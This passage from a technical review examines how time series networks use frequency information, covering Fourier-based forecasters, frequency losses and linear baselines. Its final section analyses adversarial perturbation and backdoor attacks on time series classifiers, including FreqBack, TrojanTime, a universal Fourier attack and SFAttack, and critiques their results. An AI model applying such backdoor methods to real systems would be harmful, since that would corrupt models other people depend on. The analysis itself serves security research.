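Bao and colleagues call such heads "sharp" and use "diffuse" for heads that spread their weight widely. As Chronos forecasts step by step, the sharp heads attend to positions a fixed distance back in the lookback window. Removing the most diffuse 32% of heads left the copying intact, while removing one sharp head could break it. This is causal evidence, which the frequency studies mostly lack, for a mechanism that works in time steps.

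Copying and frequency features lead to different forecasts when a series contains an irregular motif. Suppose the motif appears twice in the lookback window, at a spacing unrelated to any cycle, and the window ends just as the motif begins a third time. A model that copies will complete the motif, but one that extends a few sine waves will not. On an ordinary seasonal series both produce the right rhythm, so a correct forecast there can't show which method a model uses.

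Many models that predict continuous values tend to forecast a single dominant frequency, and Bao and colleagues also trace this tendency to particular heads. They attribute it to how settings such as patch size interact with the lookback window, not to the training data. Yu and colleagues give the data a larger role in explaining why large-patch models favour slow waves.

Some tasks don't depend on periodic patterns. Wiliński and colleagues found that the first and last patches are enough to distinguish a rising trend from a falling one in MOMENT's activations, while distinguishing a sine wave from a straight line takes the whole series. In classification, ROCKET's random kernels match trained networks on the standard datasets, so evidence for learned frequency features has to come from a task like note recognition, where the label depends on frequency.

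## Models with Fourier or wavelet transforms built in

Some networks have a Fourier or wavelet transform built in, so later layers receive the amplitude and phase of each wave directly and don't have to learn to extract them in training. Most of these networks also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, so when one forecasts better, that alone doesn't show that ordinary networks miss frequency information.

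### FEDformer: attention between frequencies

FEDformer, the forecaster that Huang and colleagues cite, receives the last 96 values of each channel. An embedding layer turns every time step into a vector of $D$ numbers. The encoder then does the following:

1. It multiplies each vector by a learned matrix.
2. It takes the DFT of each of the $D$ components along the time axis.
3. It keeps $M$ frequencies from a random selection made in advance and discards the rest.
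4. At each kept frequency $m$, it multiplies the $D$ coefficients by a learned complex matrix $R_m$ that belongs to that frequency.
5. It puts zeros at the discarded frequencies and transforms back to time steps.

This block takes the place of self-attention, but it contains no attention. It is a linear filter with a kernel as long as the window. Attention appears only in the decoder, which builds the forecast. There the queries $\tilde Q$ come from the decoder, the keys $\tilde K$ and values $\tilde V$ come from the encoder, and all three are Fourier coefficients:

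$$\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Pad}(\sigma(\tilde Q\tilde K^{\top})\,\tilde V)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a softmax or tanh function. Each frequency receives a weighted mix of the encoder's frequencies, whereas an ordinary Transformer mixes time steps. Within the model, moving averages of several lengths separate the trend from the rest of the series. The output is the sum of the model's forecasts for the trend and the remainder.

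Zhou and colleagues choose the frequencies at random because a low-pass filter might discard important events. They support this choice with a theorem about a matrix $A$ whose rows each hold the Fourier coefficients of one series. Under a condition on $A$, about $k^2/\epsilon^2$ randomly chosen columns are enough to rebuild the whole matrix with an error at most $1+\epsilon$ times that of the best rank-$k$ approximation. This helps when the series resemble one another, since a few columns then determine the others. The theorem does not show that random selection beats choosing the strongest frequencies. In experiments on four electricity-transformer datasets, random frequencies beat the lowest ones.

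The default is $M=64$. A real-valued window of 96 steps has only 49 distinct frequencies, so the encoder doesn't need to discard any. The selection matters mainly in the decoder, which works on a longer series of 48 past steps plus the horizon.

Across six datasets, FEDformer's squared error was 14.8% lower than that of Autoformer, the best earlier Transformer in the comparison. When Zhou and colleagues replaced both of Autoformer's attention blocks with Fourier blocks, the error fell in all 16 comparisons, versus 10 when they replaced only the self-attention. This is decent evidence for the Fourier blocks, but Autoformer already uses Fourier transforms to compute the autocorrelation by which it matches stretches of the series.

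The results for Informer, an older Transformer, suggest that much of the improvement came from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues report them twice for the ETTm2 dataset, once in the main comparison and once in the test of different attention blocks:

| Horizon (steps) | Informer, main comparison | Informer's attention, block test | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.365 | 0.227 | 0.203 |
| 192 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.269 |
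| 336 | 1.363 | 0.382 | 0.325 |
| 720 | 3.379 | 1.637 | 0.421 |

The two Informer columns presumably differ because the block test places Informer's attention inside the same trend-separating architecture as FEDformer. If so, that architecture accounts for most of the improvement at the three shorter horizons, and the Fourier blocks account for the small remainder. The Fourier blocks make a large difference only at 720 steps.

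A second version of FEDformer uses wavelets to split the series three times into a slow and a fast part. Its average squared error was 19% lower than the Fourier version's on weekly influenza data but higher on ETTm2, so neither transform is better in general.

### FITS: a linear layer on a truncated spectrum

FITS is much smaller. Xu, Zeng and Xu (2023), in *FITS*, start from the fact that a longer window has more closely spaced frequencies. Suppose the data are hourly, the lookback window is 720 hours and the horizon is 96. A daily cycle completes 30 cycles in the window and 34 in the full 816 hours. To extend the series, a model must therefore move the daily wave from position 30 in the short spectrum to position 34 in the long one. FITS learns this mapping for all frequencies at once:

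1. It subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
2. It takes the DFT, which gives 360 coefficients above the constant term.
3. A low-pass filter keeps the lowest ones, for instance the first 72, which are cycles of 10 hours or longer.
4. A linear layer with complex weights turns these 72 coefficients into 81.
5. FITS fills the remaining positions with zeros, transforms back and undoes the normalisation.

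Of the 816 output values, the first 720 reconstruct the lookback window and the last 96 are the forecast. Multiplying a coefficient by a complex weight changes the amplitude and phase of its wave, which is all that forecasting a steady wave requires. The training loss is the squared error between the output and the data, computed in the time domain.

In this setting FITS has 5,913 parameters ($72\times81$ weights and 81 constants), counting each complex number as one parameter. It is small because of the filter rather than the Fourier transform. Without the filter, the layer would use all 360 coefficients and have about 147,000 complex parameters, while an ordinary linear layer from 720 values to 96 has about 69,000 real ones. *Neural Fourier Modelling* (2024) makes a related criticism, that FITS can't stay compact when the important frequencies are spread over a wide range.

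FITS also does badly on some data. In an anomaly detection test, it scored 99.95 out of 100 on server measurements but 70.7 on satellite data, where the best model scored 96.7. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to binary events in the satellite data, which a few slow waves describe poorly.

### FreTS: the same weights at every frequency

*Frequency-domain MLPs are More Effective Learners in Time Series Forecasting* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a nonlinear step. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network. The paper's model, FreTS, takes a window of $L$ steps and $N$ channels and multiplies each value by a learned vector of $d$ numbers. It then takes a DFT across the channels at each time step, applies a complex-valued network and transforms back. It repeats this along the time axis for each channel. An ordinary two-layer network turns the result into the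 forecast.

Each complex layer acts on a table $H$ with one row per frequency and one column for each of the $d$ numbers:

$$Y=\sigma(\mathrm{Re}H\,W_r-\mathrm{Im}H\,W_i+B_r)+i\,\sigma(\mathrm{Re}H\,W_i+\mathrm{Im}H\,W_r+B_i)$$

The weight matrices are $d \times d$, so every frequency gets the same weights. With $d=1$ and no activation function $\sigma$, the layer would multiply the whole spectrum by one complex number, so it couldn't strengthen the daily cycle while weakening the hourly fluctuations. The activation function treats coefficients differently according to their size and phase, not their frequency. The layer can therefore pass strong waves and suppress weak ones, which might remove some noise. Only the final network, which works on time steps, can strengthen some frequencies relative to others because of their frequency.

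Yi and colleagues prove that a complex-valued layer without its activation is equivalent to a convolution whose kernel is as long as the series. But the layer uses the same weights at every frequency, so the equivalent kernels can't be tuned to a frequency band. The DFT across channels is also hard to interpret because the order of the channels is arbitrary.

Removing the DFT step along time raised the mean absolute error on weather data from 0.046 to 0.051, while removing the DFT step across channels raised it only to 0.047. Each removal also took out nonlinear layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transform.

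### Learned filters, normalised bands and wavelet tokens

*FilterNet* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2024) is simpler still. It multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the window by a learned complex number, transforms back and passes the result to a small network. By the convolution theorem, this multiplication is equivalent to convolving the window with one long kernel. A second version computes the multipliers from the input, so they can change from window to window.

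The FilterNet paper motivates its design with a synthetic series made of three sine waves. FilterNet's squared error was 0.000027, while that of iTransformer, which applies attention across channels, was 0.11. But the next value of a sum of three sine waves is an exact linear function of the last six values, so linear regression on raw samples would also have solved this task. The test shows that iTransformer has a weakness on such series, but it doesn't show that a model needs Fourier transforms to predict them.

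Another of their tests compares one filter shared by all channels with a separate filter for each. All 16 errors listed for the separate filters are identical to those listed elsewhere for the version that computes its filter from the input. One of the two sets is probably a copying mistake, so we can't tell from this comparison whether shared or separate filters are better.

Fredformer is designed to correct the bias toward high-power frequencies that Piao and colleagues found in their amplitude experiment. It cuts the spectrum into bands, rescales each band so that its largest value is 1, and applies attention across channels within each band. It then combines the bands and transforms back to time steps. Piao and colleagues point out that normalising patches of time steps would not correct the bias, because it scales all frequencies in a patch by the same factor. Fredformer ranked first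 in 60 of 80 comparisons. However, the rescaling can also amplify noise. If one band holds a daily cycle of amplitude 10 and another holds only noise of amplitude 0.1, both enter the Transformer with a maximum of 1, and the model has to learn to ignore the noise.

*Enhancing Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting via Wavelet-based Tokenization* (2024) describes WaveToken, which replaces the raw values in Chronos, a time series foundation model, with wavelet coefficients. It maps these coefficients to a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, a quarter the size of Chronos's, and trains the network to predict the tokens one after another. WaveToken had the best average rank across all datasets and measures, but it is slower than models that forecast whole patches. Because WaveToken and Chronos use the same training framework, comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the transform than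 most comparisons do.

### Transforms in classifiers

A wavelet deconvolution layer convolves the input series with several copies of one wavelet, and training adjusts their widths. A common choice is the Ricker wavelet, which looks like a single peak with a dip on each side:

$$\psi_s(t)\propto\left(1-\frac{t^2}{s^2}\right)e^{-t^2/2s^2}$$

The response of a filter of width $s$ at angular frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $\omega^2e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, which is largest at $\omega=\sqrt2/s$. Each filter's width therefore determines the frequency at which it responds most strongly. The filter outputs go to an ordinary convolutional classifier.

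Short-time Fourier networks cut the series into short windows, take the DFT of each and process the coefficients with learned layers. A one-second window can separate rhythms about one cycle per second apart. A ten-second window can separate rhythms about 0.1 cycles per second apart but locates the start of a rhythm less precisely, so some designs use several window lengths at once. Spectrum attention learns one weight for each frequency, multiplies the spectrum by these weights and transforms the result back into a time series, much like FilterNet.

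All three designs guarantee filtering, the second of the four senses of learning a frequency feature. If they classify well, frequency is a useful description of the task. Training the same classifier with unconstrained kernels of equal length, then examining their frequency responses, would show whether an ordinary network would have learned the same bands.

### Why good forecasts look smooth

Papers on these models often include a chart in which an ordinary forecaster follows the slow movements of a series and misses the fast ones. Even the best possible forecaster would often show the same pattern, though the usual explanation is a bias in learning.

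The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose the future contains a cycle of amplitude $A$ and period $P$, but its timing is off by an unknown amount $\delta$, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best forecast is

$$\mathbb E\left[A\cos\frac{2\pi(t+\delta)}{P}\right]=A\cos\frac{2\pi t}{P}\;\mathbb E\left[\cos\frac{2\pi\delta}{P}\right],$$

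because the sine term averages to zero. For a normal distribution, the remaining average is

$$\rho=e^{-\frac12(2\pi\sigma/P)^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ equal to one hour, a 24-hour cycle gives $2\pi/24=0.262$ and $\rho=e^{-0.034}=0.97$. A 4-hour cycle gives $2\pi/4=1.571$ and $\rho=e^{-1.234}=0.29$. $\rho$ is lower for the 4-hour cycle because an error of one hour is a quarter of that cycle but only 1/24 of a day.

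If a forecaster predicts the cycle with amplitude $cA$, its expected squared error is $1+c^2-2c\rho$ times the cycle's variance. The error is lowest at $c=\rho$.

| Period | Amplitude kept by the best forecast | Error of the best forecast | Error at full amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 97% | 7% | 7% |
| 12 hours | 87% | 24% | 26% |
| 6 hours | 58% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 29% | 92% | 142% |

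For the 4-hour cycle, a forecast with the right period and amplitude has a larger error than a flat line, whose error is 100%. A model trained on squared error should therefore learn to flatten this cycle in its forecasts, however well it detects the cycle in its input.

The FEDformer paper judges forecasts partly by whether their values have the same distribution as the input window. By this argument the distributions should differ, because the best forecasts vary less than the data. In one of the paper's tests, on ETTm1 with a 96-step horizon, FEDformer's forecasts matched the input's distribution more closely than the actual future did. A better test for a learning bias would use synthetic data with a known timing error and compare each forecast with the best possible one instead of with the actual future.

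### Losses computed on frequencies

Some researchers keep the network unchanged and compute the loss on frequencies. Let $E_k$ be the Fourier coefficient of the forecast error at frequency $k$. By Parseval's theorem, $\sum_k|E_k|^2$ is a constant times the squared error summed over time steps, so the two losses have the same minimizers and their gradients point in the same direction. Any benefit from a frequency loss must therefore come from a different norm, unequal weights on the frequencies, or something else that changes the course of training.

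*FreDF* (2024) uses a different norm. Its loss adds up the magnitudes of the errors, $\sum_k|E_k|$, without squaring them, and can be combined with the usual squared loss over time steps. The paper's reason is that future values are correlated, while the ordinary loss treats each step separately. On weather data, 37.5% of the correlations between different future steps exceeded 0.3 after controlling for the input, but only 3.6% of those between different frequencies exceeded 0.1.

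Correlated errors do make the squared loss differ from the true likelihood, as *FreDF* proves, but that doesn't make the forecasts biased. Consider a linear forecaster $Wx$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the errors. The likelihood weights the errors by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and at its optimum

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[(y-Wx)x^{\top}\big]=0.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma$ removes it from the equation and leaves the condition for ordinary least squares. The best linear forecast is therefore the same whether or not the loss accounts for the correlations, so decorrelation can't explain why the new loss also improved DLinear, a linear forecaster.

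The change of norm is a better explanation. Suppose the errors at two frequencies have sizes 100 and 1. The gradient of a squared loss with respect to the forecast is 100 times as large at the first frequency, while a loss on the magnitudes of the errors has equally large gradients at both. Using magnitudes therefore counteracts the bias toward high-power frequencies.

The new norm also changes which forecast is best. For the 4-hour cycle with a one-hour timing error, the expected magnitude of the error is smallest when the forecast's amplitude is about 51% of the true one, compared with 29% for squared error. *FreDF* shows a forecast that follows fast movements better after training with the new loss, and concludes that forecasting in time steps makes these movements hard to capture. However, the new loss would make fast waves larger in the forecast even if the model had already learned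 everything it could.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the new loss also reduced squared error. With iTransformer, training on frequencies alone lowered squared error by 5% on ETTm1, 3% on ETTh1, 3% on electricity use and 8% on weather. But the new loss changes both the domain, from time steps to frequencies, and the norm, from squared to unsquared errors. Two further runs would separate these effects, one with unsquared errors over time steps and one with squared errors over frequencies. The second should match ordinary training, by Parseval's theorem.

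Another experiment in *FreDF*, which applied the Fourier transform across channels instead of time steps, suggests that signal frequency isn't essential. The order of the channels is arbitrary, so waves across them have nothing to do with daily or weekly cycles. Yet the squared error on ETTm1 fell from 0.415 to 0.395, almost as far as with the transform over time (0.392). On electricity use it fell from 0.176 to 0.171, compared with 0.170 for the transform over time. The transform over time helped much more only on ETTh1. Legendre polynomials, which aren't waves, also worked about as well as the Fourier transform.

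Sun and colleagues also propose a frequency loss, as a remedy for what they call spectral bias. Here too, if the loss improves a forecaster, the cause could be the weight it gives each frequency or the amplitude it rewards. Either could help even if the original network could learn fast waves.

### Removing or replacing the transform

*Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the clearest evidence on transforms inside the network, as opposed to the loss that *FreDF* tests. It compares forecasters on synthetic data with known properties. Simple linear models learned plain periodic patterns from raw samples, but did worse when the pattern changed over time or came with a trend. The paper's model, TimeFlex, separates the trend and applies a Fourier transform only to the seasonal part. Versions with the transform beat versions without it on almost all datasets. So ordinary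 layers can learn periodicity, but a transform can still help when other patterns obscure it.

To test FreTS, Yi and colleagues replaced the linear layers of DLinear with their complex-valued network, and the error fell at every horizon. On exchange rates, the root mean squared error fell by 11.4% on average. It fell by 25% and 15% at the two longest horizons, and by 4% or less at the two shorter ones. A linear layer on Fourier coefficients can't represent anything that DLinear can't, so the gain must come from the activation functions or from how the model trains. Zhou and colleagues also note that exchange rates have no clear periodicity.

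This dataset is a poor basis for conclusions about long horizons. It has 7,588 daily values, and the FreTS paper describes reserving a tenth of them for testing. That makes the test period about 760 days, barely longer than one 720-day forecast, so all the forecasts at that horizon cover nearly the same period.

Other ablations replace one transform with another. *Multi-Order Wavelet Derivative Transform for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares three versions of a forecaster that differ only in their transform. A wavelet transform that also captures rates of change did better than a Fourier transform or an ordinary wavelet transform, especially at long horizons. None of the versions works on raw samples, so the comparison can't show whether the forecaster needed a transform.

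Fourier coefficients also have drawbacks as inputs. Their phases change from one stretch of a series to the next, so only their amplitudes have the stability for which *Time Series Analysis in Frequency Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends spectra. If the window starts six hours later, the coefficient of a daily cycle rotates by 90 degrees, so its real part becomes imaginary. *Fourier Basis Mapping* (2025) criticises existing models for mishandling differences in starting point and window length. In a 100-hour window, for example, a daily cycle completes 4.17 cycles, so about 91% of its power falls at $k=4$ and the rest leaks into other frequencies. The paper proposes giving the network each wave as a series over time, which preserves the wave's frequency and timing.

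### Comparisons with linear models

Models without a built-in transform often aren't clearly worse than models with one, which suggests that ordinary networks don't need a transform to find frequencies. In the benchmark from the FilterNet paper, all models receive 96 past values and forecast eight datasets at four horizons. DLinear, which has no transform, beats FEDformer, which has one, in 21 of the 32 settings. FEDformer is also slow to train despite its transform. Its computation grows only linearly with the length of the series, but *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) found that it took longer to train than any other MLP or attention model in the review.

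FilterNet itself beats the linear models in most settings, but it does not beat iTransformer on the two datasets with the most channels. At a horizon of 96 steps, the error of the fixed-filter version was 19% higher than iTransformer's on electricity use and 28% higher on road traffic. The adaptive version matched iTransformer on electricity but not on traffic. Yi and colleagues suggest that larger datasets need models that adapt to the input.

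FITS is similar to RLinear, which applies a linear layer to normalised raw samples. Toner and Darlow's equivalence proof implies that the two models differ only in the low-pass filter at a horizon of 96 steps in the FilterNet benchmark. Their errors there are within 0.002 of each other on five of the eight datasets, but on the weather data FITS has an error of 0.166 and RLinear 0.192, a gap of 14%. When Toner and Darlow trained both models without the filter, the errors were 0.142 and 0.143. The gap in the benchmark must therefore come from the filter or from differences in the set-up, not from working with frequencies as such. Many gains that papers attribute to a new transform are smaller than this 14% gap.

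The length of the lookback window can matter even more. On road traffic, FITS has an error of 0.651 in the FilterNet benchmark, with 96 past values as input. Xu and colleagues tried windows of up to 720 values and report an error of 0.385, slightly lower than the benchmark's best result, iTransformer's 0.395. A ranking of architectures at a single short window may mostly reflect how well each one performs with too little history. *Dualformer*, from 2026, still uses FEDformer, FreTS and DLinear as baselines, so the weaknesses of these comparisons carry over into new work.

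Linear regression doesn't need gradual training, because a formula gives the best weights directly. Toner and Darlow found that this closed-form solution beat the trained linear models in 23 of 32 settings. FITS did better on ETTh1 at the two longest horizons, with errors of 0.432 and 0.428 against 0.445 and 0.460. Toner and Darlow trace this to the constant terms in its output. FITS stores these terms as Fourier coefficients, and the inverse transform scales down every update, so they hardly change during training, which happens to prevent overfitting on a small dataset. The improvement is therefore a side effect of how the Fourier transform scales the updates and is unrelated to the frequencies in the data.

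### Four possible sources of gain

Fourier transforms may help models by making their inputs less correlated, since neighbouring samples are strongly correlated and Fourier coefficients much less so. If so, other decorrelating transforms should also help. *OLinear* (2025) tests one built from the eigenvectors of the data's correlation matrix. This transform consistently beat the Fourier transform, with a squared error 5.5% lower on one set of traffic data. Compared with no transform, the Fourier transform lowered the squared error by 1% to 5% in four of seven settings and raised it by 3% to 10% in the other three. These results favour decorrelation over anything specific to sine waves as the explanation. However, decorrelation alone only rotates the inputs, so it can help only if the model or the optimiser treats some directions differently from others.

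Truncating the spectrum makes a model smaller, which could reduce overfitting. Xu and colleagues varied the cutoff of FITS on ETTh2, using 720 past values to forecast the next 96. Raising the number of parameters from 5,913 to 43,734 lowered the squared error by 1.6%, from 0.2756 to 0.2713, so the smaller model was slightly less accurate. Its advantage is that it runs on cheap devices.

**Noise removal.** The same experiment also gives some evidence on whether high frequencies are mostly noise. The larger model also used cycles between about 4 and 10 hours, and these helped a little. Toner and Darlow found that the low-pass filter made FITS worse, and FEDformer did better with random frequencies than with the lowest ones. The high frequencies in these datasets evidently hold some useful information, though not much. Filters that select frequencies by strength, as FreTS can, might still remove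 noise, but the FreTS ablations don't test this separately.

A transform followed by rescaling could correct spectral bias by letting a network learn weak frequencies as quickly as strong ones. Comparing linear forecasters with the closed-form solution shows how much they could gain, because that solution has no order of learning and fits every frequency completely. In Toner and Darlow's results, RLinear's error was at most 3.2% higher than that of the closed-form solution with the same kind of normalisation, and usually less than 2% higher. Unfinished learning of any kind, including a bias toward high-power frequencies, therefore adds very little to the error of linear forecasters on these benchmarks.

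Deep networks have no closed-form solution to compare with, so the disadvantage could be larger for them. One could train the same network with and without the transform, far beyond the usual stopping point, and record the training error in each frequency band. If the transform only speeds up early training, the gap between the two networks' errors should close.

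## Attacks that target the frequencies a model relies on

Unlike benchmarks, which use ordinary data, attacks test a model on data altered to make it fail. Several recent attacks alter selected frequencies in the signal. Much of their success can be explained without assuming that networks rely on frequencies.

### Perturbations and backdoors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find one from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each value. The standard baselines in most papers are FGSM, which takes one step along the signs of the gradient, and PGD, which takes many smaller steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019), an early example, reports successful attacks on all 42 datasets it covers. One target was a nearest-neighbour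 classifier, which labels a series by finding the most similar training series and has no learned features. A model can therefore be vulnerable without having learned any frequencies.

A backdoor attack instead happens during training, when the attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger. The attacker then measures the success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, and the accuracy on clean inputs, which has to stay high or users will notice. In forecasting, the attacker chooses a pattern for the forecast instead of a label.

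A small perturbation $p$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\ell(x+p)-\ell(x)\approx\nabla\ell(x)\cdot p.$$

Among perturbations of equal size, the increase is largest when $p$ points along the gradient, and $p$ then has the same spectrum as the gradient. An attack that follows the gradient therefore concentrates on the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive around that input, without computing a Fourier transform. Frequency analysis can still help when an attack does not follow the gradient exactly. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient component, which turns a slow cosine wave into a square wave with 19% of its power at higher frequencies. Frequency analysis can also help when an attacker needs one pattern that works on many inputs, or a change that survives a filter or is hard to notice.

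### Heatmaps of five classifiers

Huang and colleagues developed FreqBack after finding that existing backdoor attacks on time series classifiers often failed. They suspected that the triggers disturbed frequencies that the classifiers hardly react to, so they used Fourier heatmaps to measure how sensitive five networks were to different frequencies. On RacketSports, a set of smartwatch recordings, the two recurrent networks were most sensitive to low frequencies. The two convolutional networks and the one with self-attention were more sensitive to middle or high frequencies. Three existing attacks on one of the recurrent networks mostly disturbed middle or high frequencies, to which it was less sensitive.

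The heatmaps are evidence against a universal bias toward low frequencies. All five networks trained on the same series, so such a bias, or one toward the frequencies with the most power, should have shifted every heatmap in the same direction.

The heatmaps are weaker evidence about what the networks learned in training. There are no heatmaps of untrained copies for comparison, and a network can be sensitive to fast waves just because nothing in its training suppressed that response. The RacketSports series also have only 30 time steps, which gives 15 nonzero frequencies. Every test wave in the appendix's procedure is a cosine that peaks at the first sample, and other phases might give a different heatmap.

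A separate study offers some support for the difference between architectures. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, planted backdoors in four classifiers on eight datasets, using periodic triggers with cycles of 5, 10 and 20 samples. The average success rates were almost the same, at 67.3%, 66.9% and 66.0%. Sorting the results by network, however, shows two opposite trends:

| Samples per cycle of the trigger | LSTMFCN (partly recurrent) | The three mainly convolutional networks |
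|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 49% | 73% |
| 20 | 56% | 69% |

The directions agree with the heatmaps, but individual success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so the trends could be due to chance. These attacks also lowered average accuracy on clean series from 82% to between 63% and 67%. On one dataset, a network gave the attacker's label to every triggered series but classified only 26% of clean series correctly, probably because it had started giving nearly every series the same label.

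### FreqBack's results

FreqBack shapes each trigger so that its spectrum resembles the heatmap, retrains the classifier with triggered series, and repeats the process. Huang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets. The table shows averages over the five networks on UWave, a set of hand gestures recorded with motion sensors. Each triggered series had its own randomly chosen target label.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
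|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | |
| Static (noise replaces one stretch) | 60.5% | 44.8% |
| FGSM | 66.1% | 30.4% |
| PGD | 66.1% | 62.0% |
| JSMA (alters influential time steps) | 70.7% | 48.9% |
| TSBA (a second network generates triggers) | 65.0% | 11.8% |
| FreqBack | 79.5% | 91.1% |

With one target label for all series, an easier task, TSBA reached 99.0% and FreqBack 97.1%.

Across the eight datasets, FreqBack's average success rate ranged from 91.1% to 99.0%. According to the abstract, clean accuracy drops by less than 3%. The drop averaged 1.2 percentage points, but reached 3.0 on RacketSports and 3.3 on stock prices. The stock result means little because the clean classifiers were only 40% accurate on that three-class task.

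Another attack, TimeTrojan, searches for triggers with a genetic algorithm and uses no frequency analysis. On the three datasets where the paper compares them, its success rate averaged 95.1%, against 94.5% for FreqBack. FreqBack preserved clean accuracy better and was thousands of times faster. On UWave, FreqBack generated the triggers in 19 seconds and TimeTrojan in 34 hours.

### How much the heatmap contributes

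Huang and colleagues attribute FreqBack's advantage to the match between trigger and heatmap. Appendix C.3 tests this by removing the heatmap from the trigger's design and leaving everything else in place:

| Dataset | Success without the heatmap | Change when the heatmap is added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 94.5% | +1.0 |
| Climate | 95.0% | +1.3 |
| Stock | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| Epilepsy | 94.5% | −0.3 |
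| RacketSports | 93.8% | −0.7 |
| UWave | 88.2% | +2.9 |
| Eye | 97.0% | +2.0 |

Including the heatmap raises FreqBack's success rate by 0.6 points on average and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. On UWave, FreqBack's success rate is 29 points above PGD's with the heatmap and 26 points above it without. According to the appendix, most of the best success rates occur with the heatmap, but that happens on only three of the seven datasets.

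The appendix also tests triggers confined to high frequencies, which usually worked on the two recurrent networks despite the mismatch with the heatmap. Their success rate averaged 93.7% over all networks and datasets, so it must have averaged at least 84% on the recurrent networks, even if the triggers succeeded every time on the other three. This is probably because the heatmap describes the classifier before the attacker retrains it, and a network can learn to respond to a frequency that it used to ignore.

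The paper also argues that the heatmap makes backdoors easier to learn. On Epilepsy and RacketSports, PGD's success rate fell by about 19 points between training and test data, while FreqBack's fell by about 3. But on these two datasets FreqBack did slightly better on test data without the heatmap, so the heatmap can't be the reason for FreqBack's smaller drop.

Repeated retraining doesn't explain the advantage either, because every attack in the comparison received three rounds of it. Repeated optimisation of the trigger is a more likely cause. PGD takes 20 steps and cannot change any value by more than 0.3, while FreqBack penalises large triggers but sets no fixed limit. Optimising Fourier coefficients should not by itself make a difference, since plain gradient descent follows the same path in the time domain, apart from the step size. Comparing the attacks with equally large triggers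 and the same amount of optimisation would separate these causes.

FreqBack also computes a new trigger for each test series, using the classifier's own loss. Some of these triggers might fool a classifier that has no backdoor. The paper doesn't report how often the same procedure fools the clean classifiers, so some of the attack's measured success may come from ordinary adversarial perturbation rather than the backdoor.

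### Matching the data's spectrum

In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) wanted a single perturbation that an attacker could play on a loop near a microphone or sensor, so it had to work on most inputs and from any point in its cycle. They also wanted it to survive filtering, so they penalised any Fourier coefficient of the disturbed signal that was more than twice as large as in the original. Their data were one-second recordings of spoken words and voltage readings from household devices.

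When the signal was ten times as powerful as the perturbation, the attack changed 30% to 37% of correct predictions on speech, regardless of its starting point. A version trained with a fixed starting point succeeded 35% of the time when aligned and less than 15% otherwise. On the device data, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time.

The attack remained effective after low-pass filtering. On speech, its success rate stayed at or above 32% at every cutoff, while the rates for FGSM and a standard universal attack fell from 40% to below 20% once the filter removed everything above 500 hertz. Those two attacks put much of their power at high frequencies, where speech has little. Coda and colleagues put theirs at the frequencies speech occupies, so a filter can't remove the perturbation without removing speech too.

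The tradeoff for this robustness was weak performance on a separate speech-to-text system. At a higher volume, the perturbation succeeded there 50.5% of the time, hardly better than the 48.3% for random noise. A version with a looser limit on the spectrum reached 73.6%.

Both classifiers received spectrograms rather than raw samples, so the results can't show that a network would have extracted frequencies by itself, even when an attack works from any starting point. Such an attack can look like evidence of a frequency feature because shifting a wave changes its phase but not its amplitude.

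### Hiding from human viewers

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made nearly the opposite choice in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*. Their method, SFAttack, removes the low frequencies from a perturbation, on the theory that people notice shifts in level more easily than fast oscillations. It also concentrates the change in the stretch of the series that best distinguishes the classes. They tested it on heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds, with three classifiers. It succeeded about 83% of the time, roughly as often as six other attacks, and they report that its changes were 17.4% smaller.

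On the heartbeat data, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time without the frequency step and 82.6% with it. The attack can evidently fool this classifier with or without low frequencies, but that doesn't show which frequencies the classifier normally uses.

The paper includes a theorem that perturbations along the gradient itself contain less low-frequency content than FGSM perturbations of the same size. This can't be true in general. If the gradient is a slow cosine wave, a step along it is entirely low-frequency, while FGSM produces a square wave, which has some power at high frequencies. In the paper's results, the gradient method had more low-frequency content than FGSM in six of nine comparisons.

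Gu and colleagues measured how noticeable the changes are using mathematical distances and low-frequency content, without showing them to people. Whether fast oscillations are hard to see depends on the series. Suppose a household's hourly electricity use follows a smooth daily wave with an amplitude of 2 kilowatts. Near its peak the curve changes by less than 0.1 kilowatts per hour, so adding and subtracting 0.2 kilowatts in alternate hours produces an obvious zigzag. A perturbation of equal power at the daily frequency makes the wave at most 14% taller, which nobody would notice without seeing the original. If the series already fluctuated by a kilowatt from hour to hour, the zigzag would be hard to see.

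*Fre-CW*, the attack on forecasters, warns that high-frequency perturbations can expose an attack by disrupting a series' natural smoothness. But whether people notice a perturbation depends on the data, the chart and the viewer, while the model's sensitivity to it depends on the model's weights. For example, a convolutional classifier may be very sensitive to a fast oscillation that is invisible in a noisy recording and obvious in a smooth one. The frequencies in a perturbation also reflect the limits its designer imposed, so one can't infer from them which frequencies the model relies on.

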